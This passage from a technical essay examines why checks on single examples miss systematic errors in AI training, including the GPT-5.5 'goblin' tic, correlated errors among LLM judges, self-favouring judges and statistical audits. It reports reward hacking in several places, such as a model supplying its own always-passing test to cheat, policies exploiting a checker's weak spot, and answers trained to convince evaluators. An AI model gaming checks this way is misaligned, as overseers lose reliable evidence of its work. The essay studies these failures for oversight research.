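OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". These examples could have fed the loop, but the search doesn't show how many came from Nerdy training, or how often GPT-5.5 would have mentioned goblins without them.

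### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The habit can reach ordinary answers through reused text. It can also spread because reinforcement learning under the Nerdy prompt changes weights that the model also uses without the prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concludes that the wider habit probably came from Nerdy training.

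A similar relative rise can mean very different amounts. If mentions went from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both would have risen tenfold. The result is also hard to reconcile with the figures from ChatGPT, where mentions grew by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality and 64% under the default one. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because the first tracks samples during training and the second compares released versions. But the spread that users encountered was very uneven, and it was strongest in the other informal personalities.

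An outside experiment complicates OpenAI's explanation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small models to copy thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. A model trained with the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts, and a Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with the training prompt and 39.4% with others.

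The habit's spread to other prompts depended heavily on earlier training. When a model was trained to mention goblins under one system prompt, they appeared in 0.4% of its answers under other prompts, averaged over three prompts. If the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the share of answers with goblins under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all of a model's personalities share parts of a default one, so changes to the default affect the others.

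If ChatGPT works similarly, training under a distinctive prompt like Nerdy may not have been enough to spread the goblin habit. The habit may already have been present in ordinary answers, or goblin text may have entered the fine-tuning data without the Nerdy prompt. But these models learned by copying examples, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems, with a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. The model learned to cheat by supplying its own test that always passed. It cheated this way in 49.8% of answers with the training prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat.

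GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Users' choice of personality therefore can't explain the increase, but this doesn't establish which part of training was responsible. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the goblins could have come from the reward, the reused text or both. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

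### Repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. They would have dropped even if the model hadn't changed, because Nerdy had produced two-thirds of them.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words, though such a filter removes only tics that someone has already noticed. The filter needed some judgement because OpenAI had found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

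These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention goblins or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer objects that this leaves the cause untouched. That is true of GPT-5.5, whose weights still carry the tendency, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. The criticism is less fair to the repair as a whole, which also changed the reward and the data.

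Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain a habit without using a list of words. While training a model under one prompt, they penalised it for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. For the Qwen model trained as a "helpful assistant", the share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed about the same, at 61.0%. In a product like ChatGPT, this might have limited the goblins to the Nerdy personality, though its users would still have seen them.

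The best test of what caused the goblins would be to train a model after removing only the Nerdy reward or only the old fine-tuning data. OpenAI changed both together and has given no figures for a model trained afterwards.

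## Why checks on single examples miss systematic error

Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins would have passed a sensible review, because a "little goblin" in one answer "could be harmless, even charming", as OpenAI remarks. The problem was how often they appeared. A check on single examples can miss a systematic error for four reasons: a verdict on one example doesn't show how often something occurs, the checker may make the same mistake, the outputs may look the same whichever answer is true, and training may change the outputs after someone has validated the check. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others in place.

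### A verdict on one answer carries no frequency

Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers mention a goblin, and an update raises the share by 175%, to 0.275%. The percentage rise is the one OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1, but the starting rate is invented. A reviewer then reads 200 answers from the new version. The chance that none of them mentions a goblin is

0.99725²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58.

Before the update, the reviewer had an 82% chance of finding no goblins, so finding none is very weak evidence that nothing has changed. Finding one isn't much better evidence of a change, since the reviewer would have found at least one 18% of the time at the old rate. To detect a rise of this size four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the reviewer would need about 10,000 answers from each version.

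Checks on single examples can reveal a systematic error when their results are added up, but someone has to know what to count. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" more often by searching for it in each answer across ChatGPT's traffic and counting the matches. A researcher had first suspected the rise after reading individual answers, and the count tested that suspicion.

The GPT-4o update is a stronger counter-example. OpenAI later wrote that the testers who had felt uneasy about it were "picking up on a blind spot" in its other measurements. Reading single answers therefore seems more useful for noticing a new problem than for measuring one. It works worst when the problem is that something is missing. If recipes in a regional dialect disappear from a training set, as in the example of repeated sampling, reviewers have no passage to object to.

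### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Language models now do much of the checking, so it matters how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models with no obvious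 connection.

The chance figures are a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to both people and models. Part of the agreement may therefore have little to do with how the models were built, but a checker that shares a model's error is likely to miss it whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues also graded models against another model's answers. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because shared wrong answers counted as right.

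In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects quality, but with accuracy held constant the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

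Adding more judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single model.

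Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings. Differences in difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. The panel's agreement was still somewhat informative. When all nine models agreed, the verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

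### What a second judge adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer judges on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

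n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are worth 1.4 independent ones, and two are worth 1.3.

The effect is easier to see in the mistakes themselves. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of verdicts. The chance that both are wrong on the same verdict is

0.08² + ρ × 0.08 × 0.92.

In 1,000 verdicts, the first judge makes 80 mistakes. An independent second judge would repeat about 6 of them and expose the other 74. If the two judges' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.56, the second judge would repeat about 48 and expose only 32.

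A judge less similar to the first may share fewer of its errors but also be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models (the most capable ones) and those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. On those averages, a small model would dispute about 44 of the first judge's 80 mistakes and about 304 of its 920 correct verdicts. A second frontier judge would dispute about 32 of the correct verdicts. In the experiment, a mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to more independent votes than the three frontier judges, but its majority was right less often, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

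The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues report that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

### Judges that favour their own answers

The overlap in errors may be largest when a model judges its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and by the other models. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the preference grew in proportion to the recognition. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, though the researchers say the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

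A model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the judge's scores with "gold" judgements of quality. In the replication described below, those judgements came from a majority vote of three other language models, so the correction works only to the extent that those models don't share the judge's mistakes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise the best objection to findings that models favour their own answers. A model that fails a hard question may also be unsure how to judge answers to it, and will then often pick its own wrong answer even without a bias towards its own work. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much the judge's choices changed. Only about half of the earlier findings remained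 statistically significant.

The remaining surplus varied widely between models. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B assigned its own inferior answers a 43.5% probability of being better, 22.9 percentage points more than it assigned other models' inferior answers. The smallest Qwen model assigned its own inferior answers 49.8%, but this was no more than it assigned other models'. Among the Qwen models, the surplus tended to grow with size, reaching 11.9 points at 32 billion parameters.

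When a judge guesses on hard questions, its mistakes resemble random error, which mostly slows learning, but favoring the policy's own answers skews its verdicts in one direction.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

In the abusive-message filter example, a phrase in the dialect might be a joke between friends in one possible world and a threat in another. The second labeller marks it as abusive in both. A model trained on his labels therefore has the same weights in both worlds, and gives the same verdicts, confidence and explanations. A test that uses only these outputs must give the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomizing the test doesn't help. If it endorses the label "abusive" with probability q, it errs with probability q in the world where the phrase is a joke and 1 − q in the world where it is a threat, and one of those probabilities is at least a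 half.

The argument applies when the tester can't already rule out either world and uses only the model's outputs. It doesn't apply to someone who speaks the dialect, because she can also use her own knowledge. A larger sample of outputs adds no outside knowledge, so extra votes can't show that the majority answer is wrong.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general limit on estimating a classifier's accuracy in a new setting when the only labelled examples come from an old one. Even with unlabelled inputs from the new setting, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the data and the assumptions together leave a single possible relation between the new inputs and their true labels. One such assumption is that identical inputs have the same labels in both settings, provided the old data cover the new inputs. No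 method works for every kind of change between settings.

Other assumptions concern the checkers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, prove that several classifiers can reveal their own accuracies if their errors are independent. In a simple case, each classifier chooses between two labels and is equally accurate on both. Write b for twice its accuracy minus one, so that b is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin. Two classifiers then agree with probability

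(1 + b₁b₂) / 2.

Suppose three classifiers agree with each other 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. The products b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which gives

b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

The first classifier is therefore right 90% of the time, and the other two come out at 80% and 70%. (The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so one must assume that the classifiers do better than chance.)

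Logical constraints can also expose errors. A picture can't be both a dog and a ship, so if one classifier labels it "dog" and another labels it "ship", at least one of them is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) used such constraints on four real datasets and estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points without labels.

That success is the best objection to the two-worlds argument, because what is impossible in general may still work well enough in practice. It works when the independence assumption is true, but the outputs don't show whether it is. For example, if three judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, any two of them agree about 93.5% of the time. The formula for independent classifiers then estimates their accuracy at nearly 97%, which leaves out more than half of their errors.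 Three independent judges with that higher accuracy would agree at exactly the same rates.

### Outputs that change after the check

Developers validate a checker on outputs that exist at the time. Training then favours outputs that pass, including any that pass by mistake.

Suppose 0.01% of a model's answers to a problem are right, 0.1% use a trick that the checker wrongly accepts, and the checker correctly rejects the rest. The checker's verdicts are right 99.9% of the time, and a validation sample of 1,000 answers would contain about one example of the trick. Under the formula from the section on reward models, training with a reward of 1 for acceptance and β = 0.1 multiplies the weight of accepted answers by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The trick then makes up 87% of answers and right answers 9%. The checker hasn't changed, but only 13% of its verdicts are now right.

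The numbers are invented, but the planted "python" fault had a similar effect, and human evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers after training than before. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system can also revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures.

Training doesn't always teach a model to exploit the checker's weak spot. If the model in the example had solved the problem 60% of the time at the start, right answers would have earned the same reward as the trick, and the trick would have made up less than 0.2% of answers by the end. The risk is greatest on problems where the model can fool the checker more easily than it can find the right answer.

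Developers can also revalidate the checker during training, which addresses this difficulty well if the new validation uses something other than the checker. However, it is hard to know when to do this. In their tests of majority-vote training, Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of a fixed training budget instead of peak accuracy, because in practice nobody knows in advance when accuracy will begin to decline.

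### How the cases differ

| Case | Feedback signal | Check it passed | Distortion | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Pseudo-labels | Confidence of at least 0.95 | Ships labelled as planes | Class totals and withheld labels |
| Majority votes | The commonest answer | Winning the vote | One model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% accuracy | Withheld answers |
| Retraining on generated data | Synthetic text and other samples | A verifier's acceptance, or no check | Loss of rare content, drift towards the verifier's bias | Comparison with real data or a known truth |
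| Number lists | Lists written by a teacher model | A format filter | Students named the teacher's favourite animal | Questions to the student, with a neutral teacher for comparison |
| Reward models | Learned scores | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Higher scores for jargon and unearned confidence | Rewritten answers, compared with human choices or known answers |
| GPT-4o update | Combined rewards, including thumbs-up clicks | Offline evaluations and an A/B test | Flattery | Use after release |
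| Goblins | The Nerdy reward | Each mention looked harmless | A verbal tic across models | Word counts and comparisons within the same task |

Two of these checks, accuracy on held-out pairs and the A/B test, combined verdicts from many examples. Combining verdicts shows how often a pattern occurs, but it doesn't remove a bias that the verdicts share.

The cases also differ in whether a knowledgeable reader could have found the error in a single item. Anyone can see that a picture labelled "plane" shows a ship, and a mathematician can reject a wrong majority answer by solving the problem. Better checkers would help in both cases. They wouldn't help with the number lists, where the useful test is on the student model. They could catch some flattery, since one reply may be plainly excessive, but another may be a problem only because replies like it are common. The loss of rare text through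 small samples differs from the other cases because it begins as random error.

### Where checks on single examples work

Checks on single examples succeed most clearly with formal proofs, which are written in a language strict enough for a program to check whether each step is valid under fixed rules. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how common other proofs are. The program's errors don't come from the model that wrote the proof. Further training doesn't change the rules, though it could in principle teach a model to exploit a bug in the program. However, the formal statement may not express what the author meant, and a collection of valid proofs may consist almost entirely of proofs of easy theorems.

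Checks on single examples also work well against isolated random errors. Suppose a reviewer rereads the 1,000 messages that the tired labeller from the first section labelled, 100 of them wrongly. If she corrects 90 of those labels and adds no new mistakes, 10 wrong labels remain, with no pattern for a model to learn. She doesn't need information about frequency, because each correction improves the data on its own.

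This depends on the reviewer's own errors. Suppose instead that she reads the dialect as hostile but judges all other messages correctly. She corrects the roughly 90 mistakes on other messages, approves the 10 dialect messages that the tired labeller wrongly marked as abusive, and changes the other 90 dialect messages from "harmless" to "abusive". After her review, the data still contain 100 wrong labels, but now all of them are on dialect messages.

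## Independent evidence and what it costs

A reviewer who understands the dialect would catch all of these mistakes, but paying her to reread a whole training set would cost more than the cheap labels saved. She could still measure the error by rereading a few hundred messages.

### Estimating bias from a small audit

Suppose the second labeller from the first section has labelled 100,000 messages and marked 60% of them as abusive. The reviewer rereads 400 messages picked at random and disagrees with him on 40, all of them harmless dialect messages that he marked as abusive. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sets of labels as follows:

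corrected estimate = average cheap label in the full set + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the audited sample.

If "abusive" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, the second average is −40/400 = −0.10. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so about half the messages are abusive. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the cheap labels / 100,000).

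*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes/no labels, the variance of the differences is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference. Here that is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The variance of the cheap labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the margin of error comes to 3 percentage points. Without the cheap labels, the 400 trusted labels would have given a margin of 4.9 points, and the reviewer would have had to read about 1,100 messages to reach 3 points.

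The formula doesn't depend on why the cheap labels are wrong, so it works for systematic error as well as random error. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator".

Cheap labels can make the estimate worse than it would be with the trusted labels alone. This happens when the differences between the cheap and trusted labels vary more than the trusted labels themselves. A later version of the method therefore gives the cheap labels a weight between 0 and 1, but estimating that weight also takes data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 trusted labels.

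*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used the method to compare three versions of a shopping search engine. An AI judge overrated all three by similar amounts and couldn't separate them. Correcting 8,400 of its judgements with 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, produced a clear ranking. An A/B test then confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The A/B test is good evidence because sales don't depend on the judge, though it comes from a single deployment.

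In Divekar's test on a public dataset, adding an AI judge's verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. Having humans label 18 more searches would have cut it by roughly as much. The 60,000 verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 worked almost as well and would have cost about $47 at the same rate.

### Which samples can correct an estimate

The audited messages must be representative of the full set. If the company audits only messages in the standard language, the reviewer finds no mistakes, and the formula gives a wrong estimate of 60% with a margin of only 0.3 points.

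The company can oversample dialect messages in its audit if it reweights the results. If the reviewer reads 200 dialect messages and 200 others, she disagrees with half the labels, and the unweighted formula would put the abusive share at 10%. Dialect messages make up only a tenth of the full set, so the correct adjustment is still 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.10.

Reweighting works only if every kind of message has some chance of being selected. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, add that when the chance of getting a trusted label depends on the unknown truth, every method they consider gives biased results, even using the trusted labels alone. This could happen if reviewers skip the messages they find hardest. Song and colleagues also warn against auditing a model on its own training data, where its errors are usually smaller than elsewhere.

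An audit can also go out of date. The first section gave a formula for the average reward that a faulty checker hands out. Turned around, it estimates the true share of right answers:

share right = (share accepted − ρ₊) / J.

In the earlier example, the evaluators accepted 30% of wrong answers before the model was trained, and J was 0.5. After the model learned to convince them, they accepted 65% of all answers. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.65 − 0.30)/0.5 = 70% right. The true share was still 50%, so the outdated correction is off by 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for the raw approval rate.

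Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real judges. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when judging a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 when judging a Gemma model's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one of them can make the worse model look better, and in the biology test it did so with high apparent confidence. Developers who rely on corrected scores therefore need at least a small new audit for each model they compare.

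### A correct average with wrong labels

The audit of the abusive messages gives the right total, but the 10,000 dialect messages still have the wrong labels. A model trained on them will learn the same rule as before.

Adjusting the labels to match the corrected total can make them worse. If the company changed 10,000 of the 60,000 "abusive" labels to "harmless" at random, the total would fall to 50%, but on average only about 1,667 of those changes would correct mislabelled dialect messages. The other 8,333 would make correct labels wrong, so the number of wrong labels would rise from 10,000 to about 16,700.

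The same distinction applies to AI judges. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that a judge became much too lenient when most of the sample verdicts in its prompt were "yes", which inflated one benchmark score by 26.8 points. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

An audit is more useful for training if someone notices what the mistakes have in common. All 40 disagreements involved dialect, so the company could have the reviewer relabel just the messages in dialect. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) automates part of this by correcting an AI judge's confidence within many groups of answers instead of only on average. The correction covers only groups that the available data can distinguish. A small audit may also miss a group. If a group makes up one message in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has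 a 67% chance of containing none of its messages.

### Choosing which labels to buy

*When Self-Belief Misleads* examines which training examples are worth paying to label correctly. It first compares three kinds of label for the 17,398 mathematics problems in DAPO, using Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

1. True answers.
2. Majority votes among eight of the model's answers.
3. Majority votes, with the wrong ones masked so that those problems have no effect on training.

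As the first section mentioned, training on majority votes helped initially but then led to a collapse, which masking the wrong votes prevented. Masking removed the wrong votes without replacing them with true answers, which shows that the collapse came from learning wrong answers, not from a shortage of right ones. Experiments with a Phi model and with a set of logic puzzles gave similar results. Masking isn't a practical remedy because the researchers needed the full answer key to identify the wrong votes.

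They then looked for the wrong votes that do the most damage. For each problem, they calculated how strongly training would raise or lower the probability of each answer, once with the majority answer as the label and once with the true answer. They called the distance between the two sets of results the corrective advantage gap.

In one example, the model's eight attempts give the answers 3, 4, 4, 10, 6 and 3, and two attempts give no answer. The vote picks 3, but the right answer is 6. Training on the vote gives each "3" a push of +1.73 and every other attempt −0.58. Training on the truth gives the "6" a push of +2.65 and every other attempt −0.38. The distance is

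√(2 × 2.11² + 3.22² + 5 × 0.20²) ≈ 4.4.

If the vote is right, a true label would change nothing, so the gap is zero. The gap is largest, about 5.7, when every attempt gives either the winning wrong answer or the right one. If none of the eight answers is right, the gap drops to 2.8, because the true label stops the model from reinforcing a wrong answer but there is no right answer to reinforce.

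Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the practical method predicts the gap instead. One small classifier estimates whether each majority vote is right, based on the model's internal state, the spread of its answers and their lengths. The method keeps the votes rated most reliable, usually the top 25%, and gives less weight to those the classifier is less sure about. A second classifier estimates the gap for the remaining problems. The method obtains true answers for those with the largest predicted gaps, which make up 20% of all problems, and drops the rest. These answers also train both classifiers.

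The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| The practical method, with 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
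| True answers for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining true answers for a random fifth of the problems barely changed the results, because the other four-fifths still included wrong votes. Training only on the true answers worked better than mixing them with the remaining votes. A random sample is still the right choice for measuring error.

The practical method even beat the version that used the actual gaps, but probably much of that advantage came from discarding doubtful votes, which the other version keeps. The comparison therefore isn't a fair test of the predictions. On the logic puzzles, majority votes lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12.4% to 9.4%, while the practical method raised it to 91.0%, close to the 92.7% reached with all the true answers.

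The budget allowed about 3,500 true answers in each of two passes through the data. These cost nothing in the experiment because DAPO comes with an answer key. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs $1 to $10. At that price, the answers for each pass would cost $3,500 to $35,000, and expert solutions to hard problems would cost more. The experiments also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters and subjects with definite answers.

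After a warm-up period, the method never buys an answer for a problem whose vote it considers reliable. If the first classifier confidently trusts a certain kind of wrong vote, the purchased answers are therefore unlikely to correct it. Spending a small part of the budget on randomly chosen problems would help reveal such errors and provide a valid audit.

### Comparing whole populations of outputs

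OpenAI found the goblin reward by comparing groups of answers to the same tasks, which doesn't require labeling individual answers. Developers can also compare two versions of a model, or models trained on different rewards, by giving them the same prompts and counting how often a feature appears in each set of answers.

Whether researchers detect a teacher's preference depends on which outputs they compare. Gisler and colleagues compared paraphrases written by a dolphin-loving teacher with those by a teacher that had no favourite animal. The word "wave" appeared five times in one set and once in the other, but each use suited its sentence, and the difference was tiny for 10,000 paraphrases. Counting words didn't reveal the preference, but the students' answers did when the researchers asked each student 50 questions about animals, 200 times each. That test needs few resources, but someone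 had to think of asking about animals.

Searching for every possible difference creates false alarms. If two identical models produce answers containing 10,000 different words and developers test each word at the 5% significance level, they should expect around 500 apparent differences by chance. They can then use a second batch of answers to confirm or rule out these differences.

A population comparison can reveal changes that nobody would notice in one answer, such as a verbal tic or the loss of a rare subject, but not an error that both populations share. For example, two filters trained on the second labeller's labels would treat dialect identically, so comparing them would show no difference. Even when the populations differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is better.

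### Keeping records of where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. They haven't tried this approach, but it follows from their results, since the text showed no clear sign of the teacher's preference.

Such records are most useful once someone has found a fault. If developers learn that a reward favoured goblins, they can find every saved answer that came from training with that reward, including answers that a word filter would miss because they don't contain the word. They can then train a model without those answers and measure the difference. Developers can also use the records to check whether a teacher and student share a base model, which is the main condition for subliminal learning, and whether a judge was trained on the examples meant for auditing it.

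Records don't show whether the data are right. A complete history of the second labeller's work would accurately show that he labelled every message, but not whether his labels were correct. Records also miss anything people don't write down, and text that developers collect from the web may come from a model without anyone knowing.

### Training a verifier separately from the policy

A separate verifier can catch mistakes that the policy misses if it learns from better information. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use reference solutions for this. A model that can't find the flaw in a wrong solution can often find it when it also sees a correct one, so they show the reference solution to one copy of the model and train a second copy, which doesn't see it, to give the same feedback.

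In the tests, one model attempts a problem, the verifier criticises the attempt, and the first model tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On hard mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters reached 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, it reached 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the solutions accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be right.

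Wu and Raghunathan also used the verifier's feedback to train the model that writes the solutions, but they based the reward on the known final answers. This is a sensible precaution because a solution gets no reward for the verifier's approval alone.

The reference solutions provide the independent evidence here. The verifier and the policy start from the same base model, and in some tests the verifier starts from the policy itself. The verifier can learn to spot errors that the base model recognises when shown a correct solution, but it will probably share the errors that the base model misses even with that solution. Mistakes in the reference solutions would also affect the verifier. Training two models separately doesn't make their errors independent if both learn from the same faulty source.

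### When experts disagree or cannot judge

All these methods need trusted evidence at some point. If the reviewer in the audit makes the same mistakes with the dialect as the labeller, she finds no disagreements, and the formula leaves the wrong total unchanged.

Disagreement between experts sets a minimum on their error rate. If a question has a true yes/no answer and two experts disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so two experts who disagree on 30% of such questions have an average error rate of at least 15%. The rate could be higher, because they may both be wrong on some of the questions where they agree. If a question is a matter of taste, the split between experts may be the most accurate label available, and replacing it with the majority's choice would discard information.

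Experts who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to check parts of it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system for food delivery in which nothing can certify an entire conversation as correct. In simulated conversations, however, the company's records show whether the system issued a refund or only claimed to. A false claim of this kind is enough to reject an answer.

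Passing such checks doesn't establish that the rest of the output is right. The first trained version of the customer-service model completed many more simulated tasks than the untrained one, but inspection of its conversations confirmed more failures. Easily checked claims also aren't a random sample of the claims in an answer, so their error rate may not apply to the others. If training rewards only the checkable claims, errors in the others may become more common.

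Delayed outcomes can provide evidence that wasn't available when the model answered. A customer with an unresolved problem may write again a week later, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. When a company assigns users to model versions at random, as in Divekar's A/B test, differences in later outcomes can indicate which version works better, but they seldom show which individual answers were good.

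Outcomes are also often missing for options nobody chose. If an assistant advises a doctor against a treatment and the doctor agrees, no one learns whether the treatment would have worked. An outcome may also measure the wrong thing, as clicks on flattering answers did.

Wu and Raghunathan's results give some reason to think that AI models can help where humans can no longer judge the answers. A trained verifier with half as many parameters as the policy helped it almost as much as one of equal size (26.4% against 27.4%), so a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks. But they measured this on problems with known answers.

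The customer-service results are more mixed. An external AI model inspected conversations, diagnosed failures and helped to write the corrections used in training. After five rounds, the share of conversations it marked as bad had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, well below the 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. In the simulation test, which checks the company's records, the failure rate fell only from 7.0% to 5.9%, and GPT-5.4 still did better. The two measures cover different kinds of failure, so both results could be accurate. But some of the larger improvement may come from learning to avoid what the inspector flags. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, which suggests at least part of the improvement was real.

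AI judges often share each other's errors, and some judge poorly. Fiedler's result for Mistral Large as a judge of the Gemma model's biology answers was so weak that the verdicts may have carried no information. People can't always correct these errors. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training had made the answers convincing.

AI assistance therefore seems most useful when it points experts to something they can check, such as a faulty step in a proof or a missing refund. It offers much less protection when experts can judge only whether an explanation sounds right. Researchers can test such assistance on questions whose answers become known later, but those questions may be easier than the ones that stay unresolved. Success on them is thus only moderate evidence that the assistance works on the rest.
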